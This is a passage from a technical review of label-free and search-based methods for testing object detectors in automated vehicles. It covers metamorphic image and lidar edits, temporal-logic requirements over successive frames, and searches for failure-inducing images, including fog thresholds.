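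These falls in mAP cannot be converted into a number of missed lights. The mAP here averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and traffic lights are small, so a box that shifts by two pixels can lower the score even though the detector would still find the light. Lu and colleagues also show examples of more serious errors, including missed lights, wrong colours, and car tail lights mistaken for traffic lights.

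TigAug also starts from labelled images. When it moves a light, it moves the label by the same amount, so it can score the detector against the correct answer instead of the detector's earlier output. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the original images still need labels, and the relation only saves the tester from labelling the altered ones.

Three graduate students, who did not know which edits TigAug used, judged whether the edited LISA images looked natural. This took two person-months. Averaged across the edits, they rejected 27.9% of the images. The share was under 10% for rain, exposure, blur and shrinking, but between 32% and 56% for the other seven edits. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, people could not make out the traffic light. Most of the rejected lens flare images were night scenes.

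When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the detectors' mAP still fell, but by less, so the unnatural images caused some of the original drop. Rotation also turns vertical traffic lights into horizontal ones, and a detector trained on Californian roads may have seen few of those. Failing on them matters only if the vehicle's operational design domain includes horizontal lights.

Retraining the detectors with a fifth of the edited training images raised mAP on the edited test images by 67.5% on average and made little difference on unedited ones. But TigAug applied the same edits, with the same settings, to the training and test images, so the detectors may have learned to recognize TigAug's fog rather than to detect objects in fog generally.

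### Inserting objects into lidar scans

A car pasted into a photograph has to look right from only one viewpoint, but a car added to a lidar scan must also have the points that a real car at that distance would return. Lidar points thin out with distance, so the points from a car 10 metres away would be far too dense at 40 metres. The tester must also remove points from whatever is behind the new car, because a real car would block the laser.

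*LiRTest* avoids the problem of inserting objects by altering existing scans with simulated weather and geometric changes such as shifting or rotating. *TauLiM* (2022) inserts objects into lidar scans, and *MetaLiDAR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also presents metamorphic tests for lidar-based driving systems. Insertion is hardest for a detector that fuses camera and lidar data, because the inserted car must have the same position, size and orientation in both.

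*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that adds a car to both a lidar scan and the matching camera image. The tool finds the road surface in the scan and chooses a position and heading there, rejecting any position where the new car would collide with something. It then simulates a lidar with the same settings as the real one and traces each laser pulse to the point where it would first hit the car. It drops a few points and adds noise, as a real sensor would. For the camera image, it renders the same three-dimensional car using the real camera's calibration and adjusts the colours to match the scene. The new car hides only what is farther away than itself.

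To check that the sensors agreed, Gao and colleagues projected the inserted car's lidar box onto the image and measured its IoU with the camera box. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.01 when they used MetaOD for the image and TauLiM for the scan without coordinating the two. In the uncoordinated scenes, the camera typically showed a car where the lidar showed none, and vice versa. A fusion detector has no correct answer for such scenes, so its errors on them are weak evidence of how it would perform on the road.

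MultiTest uses the stronger version of the insertion relation, in which the detector must also find the new car. Gao and colleagues used it to test three fusion detectors, one camera detector and one lidar detector on 200 KITTI scenes. They counted an object as missed only if no box touched it. The four detectors that output three-dimensional boxes missed an average of 108 objects each when a search chose the insertion positions, and 72 when MultiTest chose them at random.

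Sixteen people with computer-science degrees ranked MultiTest's scenes as more realistic than those from three alternatives. The alternatives were versions of the same tool that used random positions, objects copied from other scenes, or both, so the ranking does not show that MultiTest's scenes look real. MultiTest also had trouble fitting cars into busy streets. It could add three cars to only about half of the scenes and six to about a quarter, so the hardest tests probably come disproportionately from quiet roads. All the inserted objects were cars, so pedestrians were not tested.

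### When a violation is the detector's fault

A tester who sees a violated relation would like to conclude that the detector failed on the edited image. That conclusion needs three premises:

- The edited image is realistic, meaning that the vehicle's sensors could record something like it in the operational design domain.
- The relation truly holds for this edit of this image.
- The original detection was right.

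**Realism.** *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (2024) describes several ways an edit can go wrong. If the editing tool fails to add fog, the detector can pass without being tested in fog. If the tool adds fog but also erases a cyclist, the detector is marked wrong for correctly reporting no cyclist. An edit can also do exactly what the tester intended and still produce an impossible scene.

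Automatic checks do little to catch impossible scenes. Wang and Su found an edge overlap of 98% to 99% between each edited image and its original, and took this as evidence that the edited images looked natural. But pasting one object into a photograph changes few of its edges, wherever the object is placed, so a car floating above the road could get nearly the same score. Gao and colleagues criticise MetaOD for allowing such placements.

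Wang and Su reply that realism does not directly affect whether metamorphic testing works. They have a point, because if pasting a bird in an absurd place makes the detector stop detecting an untouched car, the detector is unstable even though the image is unrealistic. But the tester cannot infer from this failure that the vehicle will miss cars in traffic, which matters more for a safety argument.

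Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, count false alarms, which few studies do. They used an image generator to alter frames from simulated drives, compared a steering network's output before and after, and checked whether violations predicted crashes. Their best relation gave 141 correct alarms and 72 false ones, so about a third were false. That rate is only a rough guide for detector testing, because they tested steering rather than detection and a steering error need not end in a crash.

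Most metamorphic relations hold only within unstated limits. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception, including that partially occluded objects should still be detected and that altering the brightness should not significantly change the detected objects. Both are reasonable for small edits and false for large ones. Similarly, adding a little smoke to an image should not change the detector's boxes, but in dense enough smoke the people in the image become invisible, and any boxes still drawn around them would have no basis in the image.

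Insertion has the same difficulty. Suppose a street scene contains a van and a pedestrian whose box is 50 pixels wide, and the detector finds both. The tester pastes in a car that stands in front of the pedestrian and covers 46 of the 50 pixels. The detector now returns the van and the new car. The tester sets aside the new car's box, compares the rest with the original output, and finds the pedestrian missing:

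| | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Original output | van, pedestrian |
| Output after the edit | van, new car |
| Output that the relation requires | van, pedestrian, new car |
| Correct output, if the requirement exempts objects over 90% hidden | van, new car |

The relation is violated, but the detector is right not to report the pedestrian, because the car now hides 92% of them. The vehicle should still keep track of a pedestrian it has just detected, but checking this requires a rule about successive frames. MetaOD avoids the problem by never letting a pasted object overlap another. MultiTest allows overlaps but leaves out any object that is more than 90% hidden.

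Partly hidden objects are still hard to judge. If the car covers only 35 pixels of the pedestrian's 50-pixel width, the pedestrian is 70% hidden and stays in the test. A detector that boxes only the visible strip, 15 pixels wide, gets an IoU of 15/50 = 0.3 with the original box and violates the relation again. Whether this is an error depends on whether the requirement asks for a box around the whole person or only the visible part.

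MetaOD treats the detector's output on the original image as ground truth, but that output is sometimes wrong. For example, the detector may have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. If the false box disappears after the edit, MetaOD records an error even though the output has improved. If the metamorphic relation is valid and the tolerance is loose enough, a violation proves that the detector was wrong on at least one of the two images, but someone must inspect them or have labels for the original to tell which.

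In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) ran half a million tests on five lidar detectors, using edits based on defects that industry experts had described in interviews. IoU comparisons flagged about 48,000 failures, too many to examine individually. Counting only boxes that had shifted out of the automated vehicle's own lane left 342, few enough to examine by hand. These are more urgent than the other violations because the vehicle could drive into an object that seems to have left the lane, though the others may still be genuine detector errors.

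### Failures that leave the output unchanged

Metamorphic tests of this kind measure consistency, so they don't catch an error that the detector makes on both the original and the altered image. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, then misses the pedestrian again after the tester adds rain. The two lists of detections agree, so the relation holds and the test passes. The test also passes if the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in both images.

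A detector that never returns any boxes would satisfy every weather relation. It would also satisfy MetaOD's insertion relation, which ignores the pasted object. However, MetaOD would not test such a detector, because the number of insertions depends on the number of objects the detector finds.

Requiring the detector to find the inserted object, as MultiTest does, would catch the empty detector. It would not reveal that a detector had missed the pedestrian in dark clothing, who was in the scene from the start. To catch that error, the tester needs labels for at least a sample of the original images.

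Grey-box access could help testers choose which scenes to label. Suppose the detector's log shows a well-placed candidate box on the pedestrian with a score of 0.28 in one image and 0.31 in the other. Both final lists omit the pedestrian, but the candidates suggest that the scene is worth labelling. The log can also help explain a violation. Wang and Su suspect that a pasted object disturbs the regions the network uses to recognise neighbouring objects, but they could not check this from the final boxes alone. With candidate boxes, a tester could trace a lost neighbour to the step that dropped it, as Miller and colleagues did for ordinary misses. If the network produced no candidate for the pedestrian in either image, though, the log would not reveal the miss.

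## Stating what detections over time must satisfy

Successive frames of a driving recording are nearly identical, so a tester can compare a detector's outputs across them without the altered images that a metamorphic relation uses. A temporal requirement states how detections in neighbouring frames should relate. For example, a detector should not lose a pedestrian in the middle of the image for one frame and then detect them again. If it does, it probably made an error, which the tester can notice without labels.

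### What single-frame scores leave out

Suppose two detectors each process one second of video, or 30 frames, in which one pedestrian is always visible. Both find the pedestrian in 24 frames, a recall of 80%. The first misses six scattered frames, which a tracker can usually bridge, while the second misses six in a row, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Recall and mAP do not depend on the order of the frames, so they cannot distinguish the two detectors. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues add that metrics of this kind need annotated objects and cannot assess tracking.

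The class assigned to an object can also flicker. Before an Uber test vehicle and a pedestrian collided in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, several sensors had detected the pedestrian. But the perception system kept changing the pedestrian's class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path, according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022). A track that ends and restarts under a new number causes a similar problem, because the tracker has to estimate the object's velocity again.

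### From "always" to overlapping boxes

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences, precise enough for a program to check. Three of its operators do most of the work here. If $\varphi$ is a statement about one frame, then

- $\Box\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds in this frame and every later one,
- $\Diamond\varphi$ ("eventually") means that it holds in this frame or some later one, and
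- $\bigcirc\varphi$ ("next") means that it holds in the following frame.

The last frame of a recording has no successor, and $\bigcirc\varphi$ counts as false there. A variant called weak next, $\bigcirc_w\varphi$, counts as true.

Engineers had long used such logics to check signals like speed, which has a single value at each moment, but a frame can contain any number of detected objects. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues published in 2018, therefore adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame. $\forall id$ means "for every object $id$ in this frame", and $\exists id$ means "for at least one". Formulas can refer to an object's class, $C(id)$, and its confidence score, $P(id)$. For example, $\Box\,\forall id.\,P(id) > 0.3$ requires every detected object in every frame to have a confidence score above 0.3.

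Comparing an object with its earlier self requires a way to remember a frame. TQTL has a "freeze" operator for this. $\forall id_1@x$ goes through the objects in the current frame and stores that frame as $x$, and from then on $P(id_1)$ means the score in frame $x$, even after the formula has moved on:

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\;\bigcirc_w\,\forall id_2.\;\big(id_2=id_1\Rightarrow P(id_2)\ge 0.9\times P(id_1)\big)$$

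In words, no object that is still present may lose more than a tenth of its score from one frame to the next. Replacing the comparison of scores with $C(id_2)=C(id_1)$ would forbid a change of class. The frozen frame can also be used to measure elapsed time. If $\tau$ is the current time, $\Diamond(\tau-x\le 1\wedge\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ must hold at some point within one second of frame $x$.

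TQTL can measure the distance between the centres of two boxes, but it does not treat a box as an area, so it cannot express that two boxes overlap. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues built on top of TQTL, adds operations on regions from an older logic of space. It writes the region inside a box as $\sigma(id)$ and the overlap of two regions with $\sqcap$. A tester can then require that an object's box in one frame cover at least 30% of its own earlier area:

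$$Area\big(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2)\big)\ge 0.3\times Area\big(\sigma(id_1)\big)$$

The same operations work in three dimensions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking, for example, that every box contains at least one lidar point.

### One requirement and five frames

Consider this requirement: a pedestrian detected with a score above 0.7, away from the image edge, must be detected in the next frame with a score above 0.6. In STPL it becomes

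$$\Box\,\forall id_1.\Big(\big(C(id_1)=\text{ped}\wedge P(id_1)>0.7\wedge \text{inside}(id_1)\big)\Rightarrow\bigcirc_w\,\exists id_2.\big(id_2=id_1\wedge C(id_2)=\text{ped}\wedge P(id_2)>0.6\big)\Big)$$

For an image 1,920 pixels wide, let $\text{inside}(id_1)$ mean that the left edge of the box lies beyond pixel 100 and the right edge before pixel 1,820. This condition exempts people who are walking out of view. The formula needs no frozen frame because it compares each score with a fixed number. The second threshold is lower than the first so that a score fluctuating between 0.69 and 0.71 does not cause repeated alarms.

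Here is a made-up trace in which every box has the class "pedestrian":

| Frame | Track | Score | Left and right edges | Must it be in the next frame? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 900, 950 | yes | holds: track 1 scores 0.66 in frame 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 1,790, 1,850 | no, too close to the edge | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 904, 954 | no, score too low | holds |
| 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 908, 958 | yes | **fails**: track 1 is missing from frame 3 |
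| 3 | none | | | nothing to check | holds |
| 4 | 1 | 0.84 | 916, 966 | yes, but the recording ends | holds, because of weak next |

One failing frame makes the whole "always" formula false. With the ordinary next operator, frame 4 would fail too, and so would any recording that ends with a clearly visible pedestrian.

The result is sensitive to the thresholds. If the score in frame 2 had been 0.69, the trace would have passed, although the pedestrian would still have vanished in frame 3.

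TQTL can also produce a number instead of a yes or no. In the patent on the logic, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023), a comparison such as $P(id)>0.7$ has the value $P(id)-0.7$, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. A negative result means a violation. Frame 0 gets 0.06 because the score of 0.66 in frame 1 exceeded its threshold by that much. Frame 2 has the lowest value, −0.09, so the whole trace gets −0.09.

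Such a number helps a program search for failures. The −0.09 means that the trace would have reached the borderline if the detector had been 0.09 less confident in frame 2. It does not measure how serious the disappearance was. STPL, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues present it, gives only true or false.

### What the formulas found in real data

TQTL's developers tried it on SqueezeDet, a camera-based detector, using a KITTI recording in which the car follows a cyclist. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) gives the requirement that an object classified as a cyclist with a score above 0.7 must remain a cyclist, with a score above 0.6, for the next five frames. The paper points out that checking this takes no ground truth. SqueezeDet violated the requirement because it reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

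In those frames, the detector had misclassified the cyclist as a pedestrian. *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* then relaxes the formula to accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, and the same detections pass. It describes the looser version as appropriate if the vehicle's motion prediction can tolerate a brief change of class. That tolerance depends on the rest of the vehicle, so it can't be determined from the detector's output.

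Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues applied TQTL to both SqueezeDet and YOLO in a larger comparison, *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. According to a 2019 article by their engineering school, USC Viterbi, the most common violations were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. The article gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how many of the violations were real errors.

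Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the SqueezeDet boxes for six consecutive KITTI frames and check their STPL formulas against them. The boxes violate a requirement that objects keep their class, because a cyclist's label changes to pedestrian in frame 2. They satisfy some other requirements only because the conditions in those requirements are never met. For instance, one requirement concerns pedestrians with scores above 0.8, and the highest pedestrian score in the six frames is exactly 0.80.

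The five-frame requirement from above can be checked against the same boxes. With an edge margin of 50 pixels, it fails three times:

- A pedestrian on the right scores 0.76 in frame 3 and has no box in frame 4 or 5.
- A pedestrian in the middle scores 0.72 as number 3 in frame 3, and 0.80 as number 2 in frame 4.
- That pedestrian becomes number 3 again in frame 5, with a score of 0.68.

Only the first case is a disappearance. In the other two, the boxes in successive frames have an IoU of over 0.8, so the detector almost certainly found the same person again and only the number changed.

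Hekmatnejad and colleagues also checked KITTI's human-drawn labels against a formula requiring that an object which suddenly disappears away from the image edge be hidden by another object. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the formula picked out three frames in under two seconds. These annotators' errors matter because testers usually treat such labels as the correct answer.

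### The cost of monitoring

To check a formula with nested quantifiers, the monitor must try every combination of objects. The five-frame requirement has two object variables, so a frame with 20 objects can produce 400 pairs. With three variables, it can produce 8,000 triples. If a frame has up to $n$ objects and the formula nests $k$ object variables, the worst-case time grows with $n^k$ and with the square of the number of frames. This bound applies to formulas that do not use a variable from one freeze inside another. An efficient general method for the full language is unlikely to exist.

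Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed their monitor on a laptop, using Berkeley DeepDrive recordings with up to 24 objects per frame. On 200 frames, checking that all boxes stay within a fixed area took 0.008 seconds. The occlusion formula, with three nested variables, took 47 seconds, and a formula comparing every box with its later positions took 64 seconds. At 30 frames per second, 200 frames last less than seven seconds, so these two formulas are too slow to run in a moving vehicle, but acceptable for testing recorded drives overnight.

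In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor designed to run alongside the detector. It receives one frame at a time and stores only as many past and future frames as the formula refers to. If the formula mentions the next frame, the result therefore comes one frame late. They connected the monitor to the CARLA driving simulator, with YOLO as the detector and DeepSORT as the tracker, and staged two scenes: a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset, and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out.

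With an average of ten objects, PerceMon needed about 0.5 milliseconds per frame for each of its two formulas, while a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. But for one of the formulas, the time rose almost fortyfold from five objects to ten, so PerceMon might not keep up with the camera at a busy crossing with 40 people. The paper doesn't report how often YOLO or the tracker broke the rules.

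One of PerceMon's formulas closely resembles the five-frame requirement but refers to the past. It requires any object with a score above 0.8, away from the edges, to have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7, so the monitor can give a verdict immediately. However, the formula catches objects that appear suddenly, so on the five-frame trace it would raise the alarm when the pedestrian came back in frame 4. A pedestrian's permanent disappearance would never trigger it. The formula also leaves out the class, so a pedestrian relabelled as a cyclist would pass.

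### Where temporal requirements fall short

**People have to choose the requirements.** Fainekos and colleagues list questions that carmakers and suppliers have no agreed way to answer, such as how many frames a misclassification may last. The logic can be used to state an answer precisely, but not to choose one. How many missed frames lead to a crash depends on the vehicle and the road.

A plausible requirement can also be wrong. PerceMon's second formula requires each box to overlap its predecessor by more than 30%. Suppose a vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, and its camera records 30 frames per second and spreads 90 degrees over 1,920 pixels. The image then shifts by about 21 pixels per frame, so a distant pedestrian's 10-pixel-wide box will not overlap its predecessor, and even a perfect detector would violate the formula. Similarly, the occlusion formula requires a vanished object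 to be behind another object with a box, but a pedestrian may walk behind a hedge, which gets no box.

A formula may also fail to express what its writer meant. Hekmatnejad and colleagues concede that STPL formulas are complex even for experts. Some of them developed a Python-like language, PyFoReL, to make the formulas easier to write. They expect language models to help translate plain English into formulas, but do not trust the results without tools to check them.

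**Object identity comes from a tracker.** The condition $id_2=id_1$ is reliable only if the tracker's numbering is. In the KITTI frames above, changed numbers produced two false alarms. They can also hide failures. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the rule that an object that leaves on the right may, within the next second, return only from the right. The six frames satisfied this rule, but partly because numbers had moved from one object to another, so the rule's condition never applied.

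They suggest replacing the test for equal numbers with a test for overlapping boxes of the same class, which would remove both false alarms in the KITTI frames. The overlap test requires a frozen frame, since the monitor has to store the earlier box's position, and it works less well in crowds. If two pedestrians stand close together and the detector loses one, the other's box may overlap the missing pedestrian's earlier box and satisfy the formula.

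**Many formulas hold even when the detector misses an object in every frame.** As with metamorphic relations, the missed object causes no violation, because $\forall id$ ranges only over objects with boxes. However, STPL accepts a stream containing both detections and ground truth, so a tester could label one frame in every hundred and require a matching box for each labelled pedestrian within a second.

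STPL does not restrict what counts as an object, so a tester with grey-box access could also write requirements about candidate boxes. For example, the tester could require that a pedestrian who drops out of the final list for one frame still has a candidate box in that frame.

### Requirements on internal representations

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) does without boxes altogether. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that translating images into objects and classes adds a fragile step, especially for concepts such as "the gripper is holding the block" that no detector was trained on. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network computes from an image so that similar scenes get similar lists. The user describes a concept with reference images, and the concept counts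 as present when

$$\min_{g}\,\lVert z_t-z_g\rVert\le\epsilon$$

where $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image, the $z_g$ are those of the reference images, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. "Always" and "eventually" then work as before. In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so "always not grasped" fails at the fourth, when the gripper closes.

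ETL has no quantifiers over objects, so it can describe how a scene looks but cannot require that a particular pedestrian still be there. It therefore could not state the five-frame requirement. It also needs labelled recordings to set the threshold, which removes much of the advantage of testing without labels. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret ETL's conditions, and that it works poorly when the network gives different concepts similar embeddings.

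The access required depends on which network computes the embeddings. A tester can run a public image encoder on the camera frames without access to the detector, but the resulting embeddings describe the scene, not how the detector processed it. Using the detector's own activations would be grey-box testing and might reveal more about the detector.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL mainly on robot manipulation. On five recordings of real robot arms, it reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81, against 0.39 for a small vision-language model, and got the order of the steps right in four of the five. The test closest to road driving used a simulated car-like robot steering around a two-dimensional map.

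## Searching for images on which the detector fails

A metamorphic relation or a temporal formula lets a tester recognise a failure without labels, but the tester still needs an image that causes one. A detector that handles 99.9% of street scenes will pass nearly every hand-picked test. Search-based testing automates the choice of images. A program runs the detector on an image, records how well the detector did, and in most versions uses the result to choose the next image.

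*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search problem by four parts: the system under test, a space of possible inputs, a fitness function that scores each input, and an oracle that turns the score into a pass or a fail. For a car detector, each point in the space might be three numbers that set the car's position, its distance and the brightness of the image. The score could be the IoU between the detector's box and the true box, and a score below 0.5 could count as a failure. Every test takes time or money, so the tester also sets a budget, such as 1,000 images.

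The choice of search space matters most, because the program cannot find a failure outside it. A search over car positions and brightness will never reveal that the detector fails in smoke, however many images it tests.

### Grids, random points and optimisation

*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) presents an early tool of this kind for car detectors. An image in the KITTI format has about 1.4 million pixel values, far too many to search directly, so the tool pastes a car onto a photograph of a road and varies a few numbers, such as the car's sideways position, its distance and the contrast. As the distance grows, the car shrinks towards the vanishing point. Because the tool sets the car's position, nobody has to label the images. It needs only the detector's boxes and confidence scores, which makes it a black-box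 method.

The simplest way to cover such a space is a grid. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 images and six require a million. A grid can also miss a region of failures that is narrower than its spacing. Random points have no fixed spacing, but they cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. If failures fill 0.1% of the space, 1,000 random images have a $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$ chance of including at least one failure.

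Dreossi and colleagues used sequences that spread points more evenly. For a region $J$ of the space, they define the discrepancy of $m$ points as

$$D(J)=\left|\frac{\#(J)}{m}-\text{vol}(J)\right|$$

where $\#(J)$ is the number of points in the region and $\text{vol}(J)$ is its share of the space. If a region makes up 10% of the space and contains 130 of 1,000 points, its discrepancy is 0.03. The Halton sequence keeps the largest discrepancy small by always placing the next point in a gap. Its first coordinate runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, and its second does the same with thirds.

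Dreossi and colleagues used Halton sampling to generate 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet mostly detected the car well but had a blind spot in or near the middle distance on the right of their map of the road. YOLO had a blind spot on the far left and also got worse as the car was placed farther away. They point out that these results come from one car and one background.

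Even sampling spends most of the budget where the detector works. The alternative is to concentrate on promising points, for which Dreossi and colleagues propose a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that uses the scores so far to predict the score $\mu$ at any untested point, along with a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the prediction. The program then tests the point with the lowest value of

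$$\mu-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose the predicted confidence is 0.40 ± 0.05 at point A and 0.60 ± 0.20 at point B. With $\sqrt\beta=2$, A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.20, so the program tests B, about which it knows little. With $\sqrt\beta=1$, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.40, so it tests A.

Dreossi and colleagues report an experiment that used only the Halton sequence, so it does not show how much optimisation helps. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) gives an indication from tests on a motion planner, where Bayesian optimisation found clusters of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid and kept that advantage as the number of settings grew. *AutoODD* (2025) warns, however, that with many numbers to vary, the model often rates several directions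 as equally promising and the search can become short-sighted. It proposes using a language model to suggest where to look. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) addresses the same problem by altering only the parts of the input that most affect the network's decision.

### From single pixels to whole scenes

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would alter a network's classification. They set up the search as a game. SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that uses no neural network, first marks distinctive spots in the photograph. One player picks a spot, and the other picks a pixel near it and sets it to its highest or lowest value. The players continue until the classification changes or the image has changed too much,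 and the reward is larger when fewer values have changed.

For an ordinary photograph, this game has roughly $50{,}000^{100}$ states. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games to the end and then explores further from the opening moves with the best results.

Most of the tests were on classifiers, including the winner of a contest to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. The program changed this classifier's answer by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image, which took about 0.3 seconds. In one case, changing a single pixel made the classifier label a red light as green with 90% confidence. Wicker and colleagues also altered a photograph of a traffic light in Oxford until YOLO misclassified it. They printed the altered image and photographed it from several angles and distances, and YOLO identified the lights as ovens,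 microwaves or TV screens.

The search is black-box because it uses only the network's outputs. On handwritten digits, it changed 14.1 values on average, while the best white-box attack in the comparison changed 8.5 but took much longer. So gradients helped to find smaller changes, but the black-box search still exposed the weakness.

The implications of such failures for driving are less clear. A single bright pixel will rarely appear by chance in a position that causes a failure, so the result matters more for deliberate attacks than for ordinary driving. Testers interested in ordinary driving now tend to vary the scene with simulators or generative networks instead of pasting in cars. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 studies that use generative models to test automated driving. They list high computing requirements and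 poor results on under-represented data among the common problems.

Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, combine a simulator with a generative network that makes its images look more realistic. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of simulator settings and renders an image from each. It keeps the settings on which the network under test does worst and whose images differ most from those already found, then mixes and mutates them to produce the next set.

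Their simulator does not have to supply the correct labels, so they compared four substitutes for the score. Two are black-box and check whether the output stays consistent when the image is flipped or when noise is added. The other two are grey-box and measure how much the output varies between runs with dropout on, and how unusual the network's activations are. The flipping score produced the most varied images and the ones on which the network did worst, and retraining on them helped most. Grey-box access therefore gave no advantage here, though the test involved only one network, which segments images of Mars.

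### How much fog causes the first failure

A search over weather can have just one dimension. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, add fog to a photograph in small steps until the detector's output changes. If $\phi(x,i)$ is photograph $x$ with fog of intensity $i$ between 0 and 1, the first failure coefficient (FFC) of detector $M$ is

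$$\text{FFC}_\phi(x,M)=\min\{\,i : M(\phi(x,i))\not\approx M(x)\,\}$$

Here $\approx$ means that the class is the same and the two boxes overlap by more than a set amount. Only the detector's best detection counts. The average over all photographs is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC), and a higher value means a more robust detector. The method is black-box because it needs only the final boxes, their classes and enough of a ranking to pick the best detection.

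Here is a made-up photograph of a street with one car, with an overlap threshold of 0.5 and steps of 2.5%:

| Fog intensity | Best detection | Overlap with the original box | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | car | | reference |
| 2.5% to 37.5% | car | above 0.8 | yes |
| 40% | truck | 0.84 | **no** |
| 42.5% to 60% | car | above 0.7 | yes |
| 62.5% to 100% | none | | no |

The program tries 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and so on, and stops at the 16th test with an FFC of 40%. If the detector first fails at 90% on a second photograph and never fails on a third, which counts as 100%, the AFFC for the three photographs is about 77%.

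Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, under seven artificial conditions. Faster R-CNN had the highest overall AFFC, at 71.9%. YOLOv11s reached 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. (Detectron2 is a software library that itself includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so the last figure is hard to attribute to a design.) The overall figures hide large differences between conditions:

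| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Changing the brightness never altered Faster R-CNN's result, so it scored 100% on that condition. The brightness condition accounts for more than a third of its overall lead over YOLOv5s.

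Pettersen and Zhu suggest using these figures to set operating limits. Faster R-CNN has an AFFC of 70% in fog, so they infer that relying on it becomes dangerous above that intensity. But an average is a poor safety limit because the detector can fail on some photographs well below it. In the made-up example the AFFC is 77%, yet one of the three photographs fails at 40%. The real results also varied a lot between photographs, with standard deviations above 30% in two cases. A low percentile would be a more cautious limit. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that nobody has matched "70% fog" to a visibility in metres, so any limit would still need converting into physical units.

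**The reference may be wrong.** The FFC compares the detector with its own output on the clean photograph, so, like a metamorphic relation, it overlooks any error already in that output. It also uses only the best detection, so a detector could lose five pedestrians in light fog and still score 100% because it kept finding the bus. The FFC can also count a failure when the detector has missed nothing. If two cars have scores of 0.91 and 0.90 and a little fog reverses their order, the best detection is now a different car, which counts as a failure although the detector still finds both. Labelling the 100 clean photographs would fix most of this with little work, because fog does not move the objects and the same labels would apply to the foggy versions.

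**Binary search can miss the first failure.** A linear search needs up to 40 tests per photograph and condition. Binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, needs about seven, but a detector that fails at one level may pass at a higher one. On the photograph above, binary search would find a failure at 100%, a pass at 50%, and failures at 75% and 62.5%. After passes at 55%, 57.5% and 60%, it would report 62.5% as the first failure and miss the one at 40%.

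Binary search is reliable only if a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one. Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether detectors behave this way, but their snow results give reason to doubt it. Average confidence fell sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow, then gradually rose again. Because this happened with all four detectors, Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the software that draws the snow. Even if this condition doesn't hold, binary search finds a real change in the output, which puts an upper limit on the FFC. Linear search can also miss a failure that occurs only between two steps.

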